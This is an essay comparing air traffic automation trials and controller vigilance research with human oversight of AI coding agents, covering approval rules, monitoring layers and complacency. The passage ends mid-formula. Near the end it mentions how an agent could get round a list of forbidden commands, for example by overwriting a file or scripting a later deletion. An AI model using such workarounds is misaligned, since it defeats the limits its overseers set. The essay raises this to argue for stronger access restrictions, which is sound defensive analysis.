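# Lessons from Air Traffic Automation Trials for Human Oversight of Advanced AI

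## How air traffic control works and what it means to oversee an AI agent

Air traffic control is a ground-based service that keeps aircraft a safe distance apart and keeps traffic moving. Controllers follow aircraft on radar displays or through the windows of an airport tower, and tell pilots by radio when to climb, turn or slow down. Since the 1980s, researchers have tested what happens when software keeps aircraft apart and a controller stays in charge of it. Those trials now matter outside aviation because companies give long tasks to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out many steps towards a goal without instructions for each one. The companies assign a person, the overseer, to monitor the agent and intervene when needed.

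### What an en route controller does

An en route controller, or area controller, handles flights during the climb, the cruise and the first part of the descent. Tower and approach controllers spend most of their time putting aircraft in order for the runway. En route controllers mainly find and solve conflicts, according to *The Area Controller*, an article in SKYbrary, an online aviation safety reference. Separation software would therefore change their job most.

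Authorities divide the airspace into blocks called sectors, and two controllers usually share each one. The first talks to the pilots, while the second plans ahead and phones neighbouring sectors. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Team Position Responsibilities*, there is no absolute division of duties between the two positions, and the team as a whole is responsible for the sector.

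The controller scans the aircraft in a loop, looking at each for a second or two, with constant interruptions from radio calls and telephones. There is no strict rule for how often to look at each aircraft, but SKYbrary gives a working norm of never leaving one unattended for more than a minute. A controller keeps this up for an hour or two before a break. When two paths look as if they may meet, the controller estimates how far apart the aircraft will be at their closest point. If that distance is less than the legal minimum plus a small buffer, and the controller cannot rely on a difference in height, the controller makes a plan. Suppose the pilot of aircraft A wants to climb through the level of aircraft B, and their routes diverge a few minutes further on. The controller clears A to a level 1,000 feet below B, waits for the routes to diverge, and then clears the rest of the climb. In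 other cases a turn, a change of speed or a more direct route keeps the aircraft apart. Many cruising flights need only a call on entering the sector and another on leaving it.

A plan like the one for aircraft A exists partly in the controller's head. Researchers use the term situation awareness for knowing what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. An incoming controller has to build this awareness at each change of shift. *Flight to the Future* (1997), a report by a panel of the US National Research Council, says the controller must find out where each aircraft is, which actions are pending, and which conflicts are so far ahead that nobody has acted on them yet. The panel noted that errors are more likely in the first minutes after the change, even though the outgoing controller is there to explain.

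### Separation, conflict and loss of separation

Separation is the minimum distance that controllers must keep between aircraft. For en route traffic under radar, it is usually 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometres) horizontally or 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) vertically. Either is enough by itself, so two airliners 2 miles apart on the map are legally separated if one flies 1,000 feet above the other. The FAA's *Radar Separation* allows 3 miles in some lower airspace with good radar coverage, and its *Altitude Assignment and Verification* generally requires 2,000 feet of vertical separation above about 41,000 feet.

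A conflict is a prediction that two aircraft will come closer than the minimum unless something changes. A loss of separation occurs when the horizontal and vertical distances both fall below their minimums at the same time. The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Separation minima infringements* (2025) gives the example of a private jet that takes off behind a slower airliner on the same route and catches up with it. While the jet is 12 miles behind and gaining, the controller has a conflict to solve. Once it is 4 miles behind at the same height, separation is lost.

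SKYbrary's *Loss of Separation* points out that even then a collision is often not imminent. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) lists the defences that normally remain: computerised alerts on the ground, the controller, collision avoidance equipment on board, and the pilots' own eyes. But two aircraft flying head-on, each at 550 knots, close a gap of 5 nautical miles in about 16 seconds, so controllers have to solve conflicts well before aircraft reach the minimum separation. The distinction between a loss of separation and a collision is useful to researchers because a trial can produce dozens of losses of separation for them to count without anything resembling a crash.

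### Why workload limits a sector

At the legal minimum, far more aircraft would fit into a sector than its controllers can handle. Welch, Andrews and colleagues (2007), in *Macroscopic Workload Model for Estimating En Route Sector Capacity*, put numbers on this. They defined workload as the share of a controller's time that tasks take up:

G = Σ τλ

Here τ is the time one kind of task takes and λ is how often it comes up. The model has four kinds of task. Background duties take 10% of the time regardless of traffic. Each aircraft that passes through takes 15 seconds for handoffs and first contact, plus 2 seconds every five minutes for scanning and updates. Each conflict takes 50 seconds.

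The number of conflicts grows roughly with the square of the number of aircraft, because each added aircraft can conflict with every aircraft already there. The formula estimates that with 8 aircraft in a typical sector, conflicts take up about a tenth of the controller's time. With 16, they take up nearly two fifths, a new conflict arises about every two minutes, and total workload reaches 80%. In earlier simulations that Welch and colleagues cite, controllers reported that a sector was full at about that workload. Sixteen is also a typical observed peak for an American sector of that size, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the team had fitted some of the task times to peak traffic counts. The FAA's *Models to Determine Airspace Capacity* uses a cruder rule that gives a similar limit, allotting each aircraft 36 seconds of a controller's time and capping a sector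 at 18 aircraft at once.

The traditional remedy for a full sector is to split it and add a second team, which still works in places. In January 2025 the FAA split a busy sector of its Jacksonville center by altitude. The old sector could take 21 aircraft in a peak 15 minutes, and the new ones can take 20 and 21. But every new boundary adds handoffs and phone calls, and the National Research Council judged in 1997 that many of the most congested regions had already been split about as far as was practical. Past that point, smaller sectors create more work than they save. Many planners saw automation as the best alternative. Based on Welch's figures, it would probably help most with conflicts, which are the largest part of the workload in a nearly full sector.

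### How researchers test a new division of work

Before using new software with real traffic, researchers can test it in a human-in-the-loop simulation, in which real controllers or pilots work simulated traffic. The controllers sit at working displays, while people called pseudo-pilots play the flight crews, answering the radio and steering the simulated aircraft. The alternative, a fast-time simulation, runs without people and adds up the tasks that a given flow of traffic would create. It is cheaper, but the FAA cautions that it lacks the controllers' judgment and way of thinking.

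Such a trial measures both the traffic and the controller's workload. The simulator logs losses of separation, delays and the time between an event and the controller's response. Workload is harder to measure, so researchers combine controllers' own ratings with questionnaires, observers' ratings and performance on a secondary task. To study how people respond to emergencies, experimenters add a scripted failure, an abnormal event written into the simulation. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) called for more studies of this kind but cautioned that participants in a simulation know something unusual could happen.

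### Gathering information, choosing an action, carrying it out

The 1998 panel sorted automation along three dimensions: gathering and combining information, choosing an action, and carrying it out. Software can help with the first by highlighting the two aircraft most likely to conflict, calculating when they will meet, or attaching a level of confidence to the estimate. For carrying out an action, the panel recognised only two settings, manual and automatic. A single conflict can involve all three dimensions. For example, software may identify the two aircraft and propose that one turn 15 degrees right, while the controller still gives the instruction over the radio.

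The National Research Council panel used a ten-level scale for automating the choice of action, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. It argued that the level should depend on how uncertain and risky the consequences are. Software can pass an aircraft to the next sector because the result is predictable. The result of an instruction to an aircraft is less predictable, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it wrongly, so the panel wanted software only to suggest a preferred option. It also advised that controllers carry out such suggestions by hand, hoping this would make them review each one first.

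These were expert recommendations more than trial results, and the panel saw a difficulty in them. It argued in its 1997 report that no designer can foresee every circumstance, so a person has to monitor the automation and step in when it fails. But noticing unexpected, infrequent events comes first on the 1998 list of controllers' weaknesses.

### AI agents and the people who oversee them

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to find and fix the bug that puts the wrong tax on its invoices. The agent decides for itself which files to open, edits some code, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again, perhaps taking two hundred steps in all. Unlike a chatbot, which leaves the person to act on its answer, the agent takes actions itself, and some of them, such as deleting records or sending messages, may be hard to undo.

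The company can oversee the agent in four main ways. A person can approve steps before the agent takes them. Someone can watch live and stop the run if necessary. Someone can audit the work afterwards from the logs and the finished code. Or the company can set limits beforehand, for instance by giving the agent a copy of the database instead of access to the real one. The first three have rough counterparts on the air traffic scale.

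| Level | What the computer does | Nearest form of oversight for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Offers nothing, all options, a few, or one suggestion | The person still decides and acts |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if the person approves | Approving steps |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Watching live, with time to object |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Watching live |
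| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Auditing afterwards |
| 9–10 | Acts, and informs the person only if it so decides, or never | None, apart from limits set beforehand |

Limits on an agent don't fit the scale well because they determine which actions are possible at every level. A single run can also mix levels, since an agent may read files freely but ask before deleting one. Finally, someone has to decide what counts as one "step" of an agent's work before it can be approved or rejected, while in air traffic control each instruction to an aircraft is a natural unit.

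*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which draws on computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, provides the most useful vocabulary for oversight. It defines human oversight of an AI system as a "deliberate human activity with the goal of sufficiently mitigating risks" in the system's use for a specific task. One or more people must monitor the system and intervene when their judgment, established criteria or the law requires it. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. An approval button that never changes an outcome is therefore not effective oversight, even if every click is recorded.

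They name three aims for human oversight, each harder than the one before. The first is handover, in which the person takes over when the AI system fails or reaches the edge of its competence, and needs enough situation awareness to do so safely. An air traffic controller does this when resuming manual control after a software failure. The second is error detection, which means spotting inadequate behaviour and deciding whether to override it, as when a controller notices that a proposed turn would solve one conflict and create another. The third is synergy, in which the overseer corrects the wrong outputs and leaves the right ones alone, ideally so well that person and system together outperform either one alone. For a controller, this would mean catching such turns without also rejecting good ones.

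Gaube and colleagues also separate the task from its oversight, which they divide into at least three layers. One of their worked examples is air traffic control. In the real-time layer, controllers check predictions and recommendations as they arrive, and each decision to accept or override one counts as oversight; supervisors watch the load across sectors and can switch off a faulty tool. In the systemic layer, experienced controllers, safety engineers and developers study the logs, including rejected recommendations, and change the software or how people use it. Compliance officers and auditors form a third layer, with the authority to demand evidence and suspend a system. For an AI agent, approving steps and watching it live belong to the first layer, while audits mostly serve the other two.

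The framework describes oversight. The paper applies it to four fields, including air traffic control, by filling in a template, but does not measure outcomes and so provides no evidence that the framework reduces harm. According to the paper, oversight that people cannot feasibly carry out is "almost unheard of" in air traffic control, whereas real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of several interacting AI agents.

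When the National Research Council assessed air traffic automation in 1997, most of the evidence on how people work with automation came from cockpits, with some from factories and process control. The panel expected general principles to carry over but warned that some effects might be specific to one setting. Findings from air traffic trials now need the same sorting before they are applied to AI agents. A finding may well hold for someone supervising a coding agent if it rests on how long people can attend to a quiet screen, or how fast they can grasp a situation they have not been following. It is much less likely to hold if it depends on a fixed 5-mile minimum separation between aircraft and an outcome visible within minutes. Most findings from the trials depend partly on human limits and partly on the specifics of air traffic control, so whether they apply to overseers of AI agents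 has to be settled case by case.

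## Handing separation to software: how the trials divided the work

Plans for automating separation differ mainly in which of three jobs they give to software: detecting a conflict, deciding how to solve it, and sending the instruction. Traditionally a controller does all three, with some help on detection. According to Nelson's memoir, *AERA 3 and the NAS Plan* (2024), the computers that ran US en route centres from 1973 could flag conflicts that a controller had not corrected, a feature nicknamed the "snitch patch". The memoir is mostly about an attempt to give software the other two jobs as well.

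### AERA and free flight

In 1981 the FAA began a plan to modernise the whole US air traffic control system. Its most ambitious part was Automated En Route Air Traffic Control, or AERA. Each of AERA's three phases would shift more decisions from controllers to software. The 1985 version of the plan had the first phase starting in 1993 and the other two following by 2000. In the last phase, AERA 3, software would keep aircraft apart in sectors with no human controllers, and people would supervise the software.

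Nelson worked on AERA 3 at Mitre, a research organisation that serves the FAA. He thought the work should be divided by speed, with software making fast, local decisions about individual aircraft and people making slower decisions about the overall flow of traffic. But the staff who balance traffic against capacity do so partly through the sector controllers, so once those controllers were gone, software would have to take over that role too.

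AERA needed a new generation of computers, which Congress cancelled in 1994 as their estimated cost climbed. The FAA had promised that modernisation would save taxpayers money, but the cost-benefit analysis, which Nelson also worked on, found that it would not. The new equipment would cost more to maintain, and any savings on staff would at best offset that increase. The benefits would instead go to airlines and other airspace users, through more efficient routes. Mitre's analysts expected these benefits to exceed the costs comfortably, but the benefits did not appear in the FAA's budget. Nelson still thinks Congress was wrong, but concedes that former colleagues disagree about what happened. The cancellation is poor evidence on whether AERA 3 would have kept aircraft apart, because Mitre never had a prototype detailed enough to test the supervisor's job.

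Some retellings go further than Nelson's memoir. Domogala writes in *Back To The Future*, an article for the international federation of controllers' associations, that "contingency was forgotten" in the effort to cut staff. Nelson, more narrowly, favoured keeping some of the larger approach control facilities as backup when the FAA wanted to merge about 180 of them into some 23 large centres. Controllers carry heavy responsibility for risk, and Nelson's main complaint is that automation makes it less clear where that responsibility lies. The cancellation interrupted research on this question, which came up again with driverless cars and AI.

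By the 1990s planners were also discussing free flight, which in its stronger forms would have made pilots responsible for separation. Crews would choose their own routes and use onboard equipment to keep clear of each other. In 1998 the National Research Council thought this might raise capacity but urged "extreme caution", because nobody knew how two crews would settle a disagreement in the worst case, or how controllers would keep track of denser and less orderly traffic. NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, later tested a successor to the idea. Software on each aircraft detected conflicts and offered several solutions, the pilot chose one and flew it, and the controller played no part in separating those aircraft. In *Comparison of Ground-Based and Airborne Function Allocation Concepts for NextGen*, Wing, Prevot and colleagues ran the same traffic under this arrangement and under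 ground-based automation. Where they could compare the two, they found no substantial difference in performance or in how acceptable the operators found them. Under both arrangements, the software detected some conflicts too late for a timely solution.

### 2007: who should choose the solution?

Heinz Erzberger, at NASA's Ames Research Center, developed an algorithm for solving conflicts from the ground. For each pair of aircraft in conflict, it lists possible manoeuvres in order of preference. It then works out a flyable route for the first manoeuvre and checks whether this solves the conflict without creating another. If not, it tries the next one. In NASA's first trial with people, in 2007, it tried turns first, then climbs, then descents.

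*Analysis of human and automated separation assurance at varying traffic levels* (Homola, 2008) describes a trial in which software detected the conflicts in every run. The division of work varied only in who chose the solution and who sent it. In the manual runs, participants drew a new route on the screen and the software checked it for conflicts. In the semi-automated runs, they could also request the algorithm's solution, then accept, change or reject it. In the automatic runs, the algorithm worked alone. Each run lasted 30 minutes and covered two sectors, which together held about 30 aircraft at normal traffic, 60 at double and 90 at triple. Conflicts rose faster than traffic, from about 6 per run to 42 and then 90.

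Average losses of separation per run were as follows.

| Traffic | Manual | Semi-automated | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Double | 1.81 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Triple | 28.19 | 4.13 | 3.50 |

Controllers working manually could not keep aircraft separated at triple traffic, with almost one loss of separation a minute. One retired controller gave up during both manual runs at that level, and Homola had to exclude that person from much of the analysis.

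Almost all of the improvement came from the suggested solutions. At triple traffic, they cut losses of separation from about 28 to about 4, and removing the person entirely only lowered the figure to 3.5. At double traffic, the automatic runs were slightly worse than the semi-automated ones. But NASA ran the automatic mode only twice at each traffic level, so neither of these small differences means much.

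The task was much easier than a controller's real job, so this result is weaker support for keeping a person in charge of each decision than it looks. Participants only had to solve conflicts, and they could start 12 minutes ahead, while the algorithm waited until 8. Only four of the nine were retired controllers; the others were four private pilots and a student. Homola deliberately left out software failures, over-reliance and loss of situation awareness. Four losses of separation in half an hour would also be far too many in real airspace, whoever made the decisions.

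### 2010: a full control room

NASA followed this with a 2008 trial that included scripted failures, and then in early 2010 with the most realistic test of the series. *Automated Air Traffic Control Operations with Weather and Time-Constraints* (Prevot, 2011) describes the 2010 test as exploratory. Twelve active and retired controllers and managers worked eight high-altitude sectors around Kansas City and Indianapolis in three-hour runs over four afternoons. Teams of three shared two neighbouring sectors, so each person could take a half-hour break after an hour of work. Each run had either 2,216 or 3,060 aircraft, with storms during half of the run and arrival schedules to meet at several airports. At times a single controller handled more than 60 aircraft in one sector, where the normal limit was 18.

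*Allocation of Functions in a Far-Term Air Traffic Control Environment*, by Homola, Martin and colleagues, describes who did what. The tasks are grouped below into detecting, deciding and acting.

| Task | Detects | Decides | Sends the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic conflict (three minutes or more ahead), small change needed | Software | Software | Software |
| Strategic conflict, large change needed | Software | Controller, with software's help on request | Controller |
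| Tactical conflict (less than three minutes ahead) | Software | Software | Software |
| Returning an aircraft to its route after a tactical turn | Software | Controller | Controller |
| Avoiding storms | Software | Controller | Controller |
| Meeting arrival schedules | Controller, using a software timeline | Controller | Controller |
| Handing an aircraft to the next sector | Software | Software | Software |

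The controllers managed separation by exception, meaning that software handled the routine cases and passed the rest to them. They still had plenty of ordinary work with weather and schedules.

Suppose two airliners are on course to lose separation in eight minutes. The software looks for a solution and checks it against three limits: a turn of no more than 60 degrees, an altitude change of less than 2,200 feet, and a speed change of no more than 50 knots. If the solution is within all three, the software sends it over a digital link to the aircraft's flight computer, which loads and flies it. The controller sees a box in a list of conflicts turn from cyan to green. This is roughly level 7 on the Council's ten-level scale, where the computer acts and then informs the person.

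If the solution exceeds any of the limits, the box turns yellow and the controller has to resolve the conflict. Wing and colleagues give a 4,000-foot height change as an example. The controller can approve the solution anyway, look for a different route, or move the other aircraft. In the 2010 trial, the controller could also call the pilot on the radio or draw a route by hand while the software checked it for conflicts.

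This arrangement no longer applied when less than three minutes remained before a predicted loss of separation. A separate program calculated a turn for one or both aircraft and sent it about two minutes before the predicted loss. The 60-degree limit did not cover these turns, and nearly a fifth of the 508 that the program sent were sharper than that. Each turn left the aircraft on a heading with no route to its destination, so the controller had to build a new route. Until then, the software could predict the aircraft's path only five minutes straight ahead.

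The software had to ask the controller before making a big change if there was time, but it could make an even bigger one without asking if there wasn't. This is defensible, since a controller with 50 aircraft on the screen can hardly study a conflict in two minutes, but it meant that the most urgent decisions were the least supervised.

### What happened to the traffic

The software detected 2,819 conflicts over 96 sector-hours (eight sectors for twelve hours), or about one every two minutes in each sector. In Welch and colleagues' model, a sector without automation reaches capacity when conflicts occur at roughly that rate. The software detected 87% of the conflicts at least three minutes ahead.

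Controllers nevertheless sent 69% of all instructions (5,059 of 7,296), or nearly one a minute in each sector. This surprised Homola and colleagues until they sorted the instructions by purpose. About 40% of the controllers' instructions were for schedules and 22% for weather. Another 22% mostly put aircraft back on their routes or tidied up the routes. Only 8% were purely to solve conflicts. Setting aside the 9% of controllers' instructions that served several purposes, software sent about 85% of the instructions that dealt with conflicts. The 69% figure is therefore a poor measure of who was keeping the aircraft apart. Participants said that spotting an imminent conflict without the software would have been "almost impossible".

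The new division of work also changed what made the controllers' job hard. Their workload ratings rose with storms and tight schedules, which they were responsible for handling, but not with the number of aircraft. On that point the automation did what its designers hoped, because in the existing system the number of aircraft determines when a sector is full.

The safety results were less convincing. NASA had arranged the traffic so that 1,450 losses of separation would occur if nobody intervened, and 42 occurred. That is about 97% fewer, but still a great many for twelve hours across eight sectors. For scale, Homola's thesis cites 681 operational errors in two of the FAA's more serious categories for the whole United States in 2005. The comparison is loose because the FAA's figure leaves out milder cases and the simulated traffic was two to three times as dense.

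In all 42 cases, the software either detected the problem with less than three minutes to go or did not detect it at all, so none began as a strategic conflict. More than two thirds involved an aircraft climbing or descending. The software predicts the paths of these aircraft less accurately than those of aircraft in level flight, because they depend on things like the aircraft's weight and the pilot's technique. Climbing or descending aircraft were involved in 25% of strategic conflicts and 63% of tactical ones.

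An automated tactical turn played some part in 22 of the 42. Homola and colleagues say that in these cases the turn either caused the loss of separation or failed to prevent it, and they decline to blame the algorithm, which often received its information late. That seems fair for the turns that came too late to help. It is less persuasive for the new conflicts that some turns created. Prevot reviewed the recordings and attributed 24% of the losses at least partly to secondary conflicts after a tactical turn. Late or missing detection contributed to 64%, and errors of judgment by controllers to 12%. (A loss could have more than one cause.)

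In another 12%, the controller's solution clashed with the software's. One participant described stopping an aircraft's descent to keep it above crossing traffic, but the software turned the crossing aircraft anyway. Another complained that the software turned aircraft right while they were turning left to rejoin their route. Several wanted to be able to switch the tactical program off, or to have it stop whenever they stepped in. Erzberger's wider design includes both functions, but NASA deliberately left them out of this trial.

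Participants generally liked the arrangement, rating their role 4.33 out of 5 for acceptability. Most accepted responsibility for any conflict they intervened in, though some made an exception for conflicts that reached them too late. After runs in which they had felt underused, they most wanted to take back the job of approving climbs and descents, followed by solving short-term conflicts. After busy runs, they most wanted to give away the job of putting aircraft back on their routes. These requests were sensible, because approving climbs and descents would have given people some control over the flights that the software predicted worst, and giving away the rerouting would have relieved them of a chore that the software had created.

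### The Council's advice, in the light of the trials

The National Research Council's 1998 panel had recommended that automation only make suggestions wherever the consequences were uncertain or risky. Anyone who wanted to automate more would have to show that the design prevented loss of vigilance, situation awareness, skill and teamwork, and that people could recover from a failure. The panel also advised that pilots actively choose to load instructions into an aircraft's flight computer, rather than have them loaded automatically. NASA's 2010 design departed from both recommendations.

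The results support the panel on one point, its decision to tie the limit on automation to uncertainty. NASA's three limits were based instead on how much a manoeuvre would disrupt a flight, so they would allow a ten-degree turn based on a bad prediction of a climbing aircraft's path but not a 4,000-foot descent based on an excellent prediction. The losses of separation clustered where predictions were poor, as the panel's criterion would suggest. The software handled strategic conflicts well. It sent 1,729 solutions by itself, and NASA found no loss of separation that had developed directly from a conflict the software had caught in time.

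The panel's advice that software should only make suggestions is harder to defend at the traffic levels NASA was testing. A person has to judge every suggestion, and by 2010 that would have meant one every two minutes, on top of about one instruction a minute for other purposes. The 2007 participants received suggestions even more often, and they coped only in the sense that they did far better than with no help. The advice makes most sense when traffic is light enough for the controller to assess each suggestion properly. Above that level, the practical alternatives are to let the software do more or to let in fewer aircraft.

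The panel also wanted designers who automated decisions heavily to consider letting users adjust the degree of automation to the situation. This idea fits the 2010 complaints well, and an off switch for the tactical program would have been a simple version of it.

### What control rooms adopted

Very little of this has reached working control rooms. The only AERA function Nelson knew to be in use by 2011 was a version of the flight plan probe, which checks planned routes for upcoming conflicts. It helps the controller detect conflicts but leaves the controller to decide what to do and act. In 2024, Nelson still described air traffic control as manual.

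Domogala notes, with some scepticism, that European governments are counting on automation to relieve crowded airspace. In a proposal Domogala describes, machine learning would first suggest solutions to controllers and later solve conflicts by itself. AERA's sequence was much the same forty years earlier.

In the United States, meanwhile, the FAA launched an $875 million programme in September 2026 that uses AI to make the airspace more efficient (Rose, 2026, *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*). Critics object that it will not solve the bigger problems of air traffic control. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) covers the introduction of an AI tool at airports around Washington. Don Beyer, a Virginia congressman who had been sceptical of the tool, said that a conversation with the head of the FAA had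 eased some of his worries. Efficiency is a more modest goal than AERA's, because software can improve the flow of traffic a good deal without deciding how to keep two aircraft apart.

### From the deferral rule to permissions for AI agents

A company that uses a coding agent has to write its own version of NASA's deferral rule by deciding which actions the agent may take alone and which need a person's approval. For example, the company might let the agent fixing the tax on its invoices read any file and run tests, but require approval before it changes the billing database.

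NASA could state its limits in degrees, feet and knots, but they still turned out to measure the wrong thing. Permissions for agents are usually based on the type of action, which is an even cruder measure. Changing one digit in a tax rate is a tiny edit that could put the wrong amount on every invoice a company sends, while deleting a thousand temporary files looks drastic but may be harmless. A better rule would depend on what the action affects, how many people or records it touches, and whether anyone can reverse it. It should also consider how sure the agent has reason to be, although the company would then need some evidence that the agent's confidence is reliable.

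Such a rule also does nothing about undetected problems. The 42 losses of separation never produced a yellow box because the software did not predict them in time for the rule to apply. Similarly, an agent that misunderstands how the tax works might make only permitted changes, so the overseer would never receive a request. Tightening the limits would not help much. The company needs an independent check on the result, such as comparing the new invoices with a set that an accountant has already verified.

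Most agents can wait for a human, which is a large advantage. NASA let the tactical program act alone because an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air while the controller thinks. A half-finished bug fix can usually sit until the next morning, so the company has much less reason to exempt urgent actions from approval. For exceptions, such as an agent that defends a network during an attack, the company has to decide in advance what happens if nobody answers, and it would be wise to allow only actions that it can undo.

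When a conflict reached a controller in the 2010 trial, the controller could see both aircraft, request a solution, alter it, and find out at once whether the altered route caused problems elsewhere. An approval request that shows a line of code and two buttons offers no comparable tools. The volume was also manageable, at only about four instructions an hour in each sector purely for conflicts. An AI agent that asks for approval every minute would give its overseer far more to review, even under the same rule.

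The clashes between controllers and the tactical program suggest that when a person takes over a task, the agent should stop working on it until the person hands it back. If a person starts to repair the billing database by hand while the agent is still working on it, each may undo the other's work, as happened with the crossing aircraft.

Finally, NASA's resolution software had only one way to reach an aircraft, and the limits applied there. A coding agent often has many ways to get the same result. An agent that lacks permission to delete a file may still be able to overwrite it with an empty one or write a script that deletes it later. A list of forbidden commands is therefore easy to get around, even by accident. It is safer to restrict what the agent's account can access, so that no command it tries can reach the billing database.

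## Why attention fades when a person only watches

Most designs leave the overseer to notice problems that a deferral rule does not refer to a person. The typical failure is what psychologists call complacency, in which a person relies on automation, checks it too little, and misses its mistakes.

The standard explanation is that reliable software rarely fails, so checks almost always find nothing and the person makes fewer of them. Their attention shifts to other work, and when the software does fail, they notice late or not at all. Someone overseeing the agent that fixes the tax on a company's invoices might read every changed line in the first week, but by the sixth week skim the agent's summary while answering email.

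A person who only watches can miss problems for three reasons, which can occur separately. They get tired of watching. They may also decide, sometimes sensibly, that a reliable system needs less checking. And they remember less about changes they did not make themselves, so they can see a problem without knowing enough to recognise it. A rest break helps with tiredness but does little about the other two.

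### Tiredness and competing tasks

In 1948 Mackworth gave people a laboratory task called the Clock Test and found that they detected fewer rare signals after about half an hour on watch. *Vigilance and Sustained Attention*, an online digest of this research, adds Raja Parasuraman's 1979 refinement that people become worse at perceiving the signals only if the task both loads their memory and presents events rapidly. Watching an AI agent stream through hundreds of steps may meet both conditions. A programmer who reads the finished code at their own pace at least avoids the rapid events.

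*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) later provided the first performance data on complacency. Forty people completed four half-hour sessions of a desktop flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the software missed. The software's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

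After about 20 minutes, people monitoring automation with constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than people monitoring automation with variable reliability. But when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether reliability was constant or variable. Tiredness from watching is therefore a poor explanation for the misses, because if it were the main cause, people who only watched should have done badly too. People did badly only when steering and fuel tasks competed for their attention.

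The result also complicates the first step of the standard explanation. The constant group included people whose software performed poorly throughout, which gave them good reason to monitor it. The groups differed in whether the software's reliability changed, so steadiness may matter as much as quality. An overseer could get used to a mediocre AI agent as well as to a good one.

### Controllers who watched and controllers who acted

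In 2001, Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman studied this question in air traffic control with an experiment on free flight, which would leave controllers mostly watching. According to *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, an online summary of their paper, fewer than twenty certified controllers worked the same simulated traffic in two roles. In active control, they found conflicts and instructed pilots to resolve them. In passive monitoring, they only clicked a button when they noticed a conflict. The researchers rotated the sector boundaries, routes and call signs so that any difference in performance would come from the role and not the particular traffic.

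Controllers flagged conflicts an average of 251 seconds ahead when they were in control and 197 seconds ahead when they were watching. The whole difference came from dense traffic. Watching delayed detection by almost two minutes with about 17 aircraft, but caused no delay with about 11. A sector is full at roughly 17 aircraft in Welch and colleagues' workload model, so the delay appeared when controllers had little attention to spare.

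Watching did not significantly increase the share of conflicts that controllers missed altogether. That share depended mainly on traffic, rising from 15% in moderate traffic to 65% in dense traffic. The experiment shows that controllers who only watch notice conflicts later, though people often cite it as proof that they miss more of them. The delay is still serious in en route control, because a controller who finds a conflict two minutes later has two minutes less to solve it.

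In the same experiment, controllers correctly recalled 17% of aircraft altitudes when they were in control and 6% when they were watching. This fits the idea that people remember what they have decided themselves, since a controller who has just cleared an aircraft to a new level has a reason to know the level. But the difference was only marginally significant, and recall of horizontal positions was below 30% in both roles. Workload did not differ significantly between the roles, perhaps because controllers who were watching put the effort they saved on solving conflicts into looking for them.

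An earlier FAA study examined the controller's picture of the traffic in more detail. Endsley, Mogford and colleagues (1997), in *Effect of Free Flight Conditions on Controller Performance, Workload, and Situation Awareness*, brought ten controllers from the Jacksonville center to a simulator for 80 runs under four sets of rules:

- Under current procedures, aircraft followed the usual airways and pilots needed permission to deviate.
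- Under direct routing, aircraft flew straight to their destinations, but pilots still needed permission to deviate.
- Under announced deviation, pilots told the controller what they were about to do and did it, unless the controller objected.
- Under unannounced deviation, they simply did it.

Each run had two storms and an area of turbulence, which gave pilots reasons to change course or height. The experimenters froze the simulation and blanked the screen four times per run. Each time, the controller marked the aircraft on an empty map and answered questions about them, such as which sector each would enter next. Controllers placed fewer aircraft correctly when pilots could deviate without permission. They were worse at naming the next sector under all three forms of free flight. Seven of the 13 losses of separation occurred in runs with unannounced deviation, but with numbers this small,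 the pattern could be chance (p = 0.08).

Watching cannot be the only reason controllers had a poorer picture of the traffic. Under direct routing, they kept full authority over the pilots but knew the positions of fewer of the aircraft under their control than they did with the usual airways. They had lost the familiar pattern of routes, which normally lets a controller guess where an aircraft is going. Endsley and colleagues suggest that lower predictability drove much of the effect. The 2001 experiment is a cleaner test of watching because it kept the traffic the same in both roles.

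In what may be the most useful result for oversight, the controllers rated their own performance about equally under all four sets of rules, while supervisors from their own center, watching over their shoulders, rated it lower under both kinds of free deviation. The two sets of ratings were practically uncorrelated (r = 0.08). Neither set tracked the losses of separation, so the supervisors were not necessarily right, but an organisation relying on the controllers' ratings would have seen no problem.

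### An aid that usually works

In both studies, controllers watched pilots, not software. In either case the controller doesn't make the decisions, but people may trust a computer differently from a pilot. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, came closer to AI oversight by giving experienced controllers software that detected conflicts in simulated free flight.

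In the first experiment the aid worked reliably, and controllers performed better with less mental workload. In the second, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers were better at detecting one particular conflict by hand than with the aid. The complacency account predicts this pattern, and here it appeared among air traffic controllers using actual automation. Whether controllers would be safer without the aid depends on how often it fails and how much it helps the rest of the time. In NASA's 2007 trial, help from software prevented most of the losses of separation at triple traffic.

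A detection tool can also draw attention away from other aircraft without making anyone complacent. In *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014) tried to explain losses of separation that occurred in Swedish airspace in 2011 and 2012 while the conflict detection tool was working as designed. They suggest that controllers may face a trade-off, because time spent examining the conflicts on the tool's list is time not spent searching for others. A busy, conscientious controller can therefore miss a conflict that isn't on the list. The same could happen to a programmer who carefully checks every warning from an agent but never reads the code that produced no warnings.

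### When checking less is the right decision

Calling someone complacent implies that they should have checked more, but often they were right not to. Checking takes time, and if a system hardly ever fails, that time may be worth more than preventing the few failures that checking would catch.

Take the invoice agent again. Suppose a proper check of one change takes a programmer ten minutes, costs the company $15, and catches 40% of serious faults. The check is worth making if

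p × d × L > c

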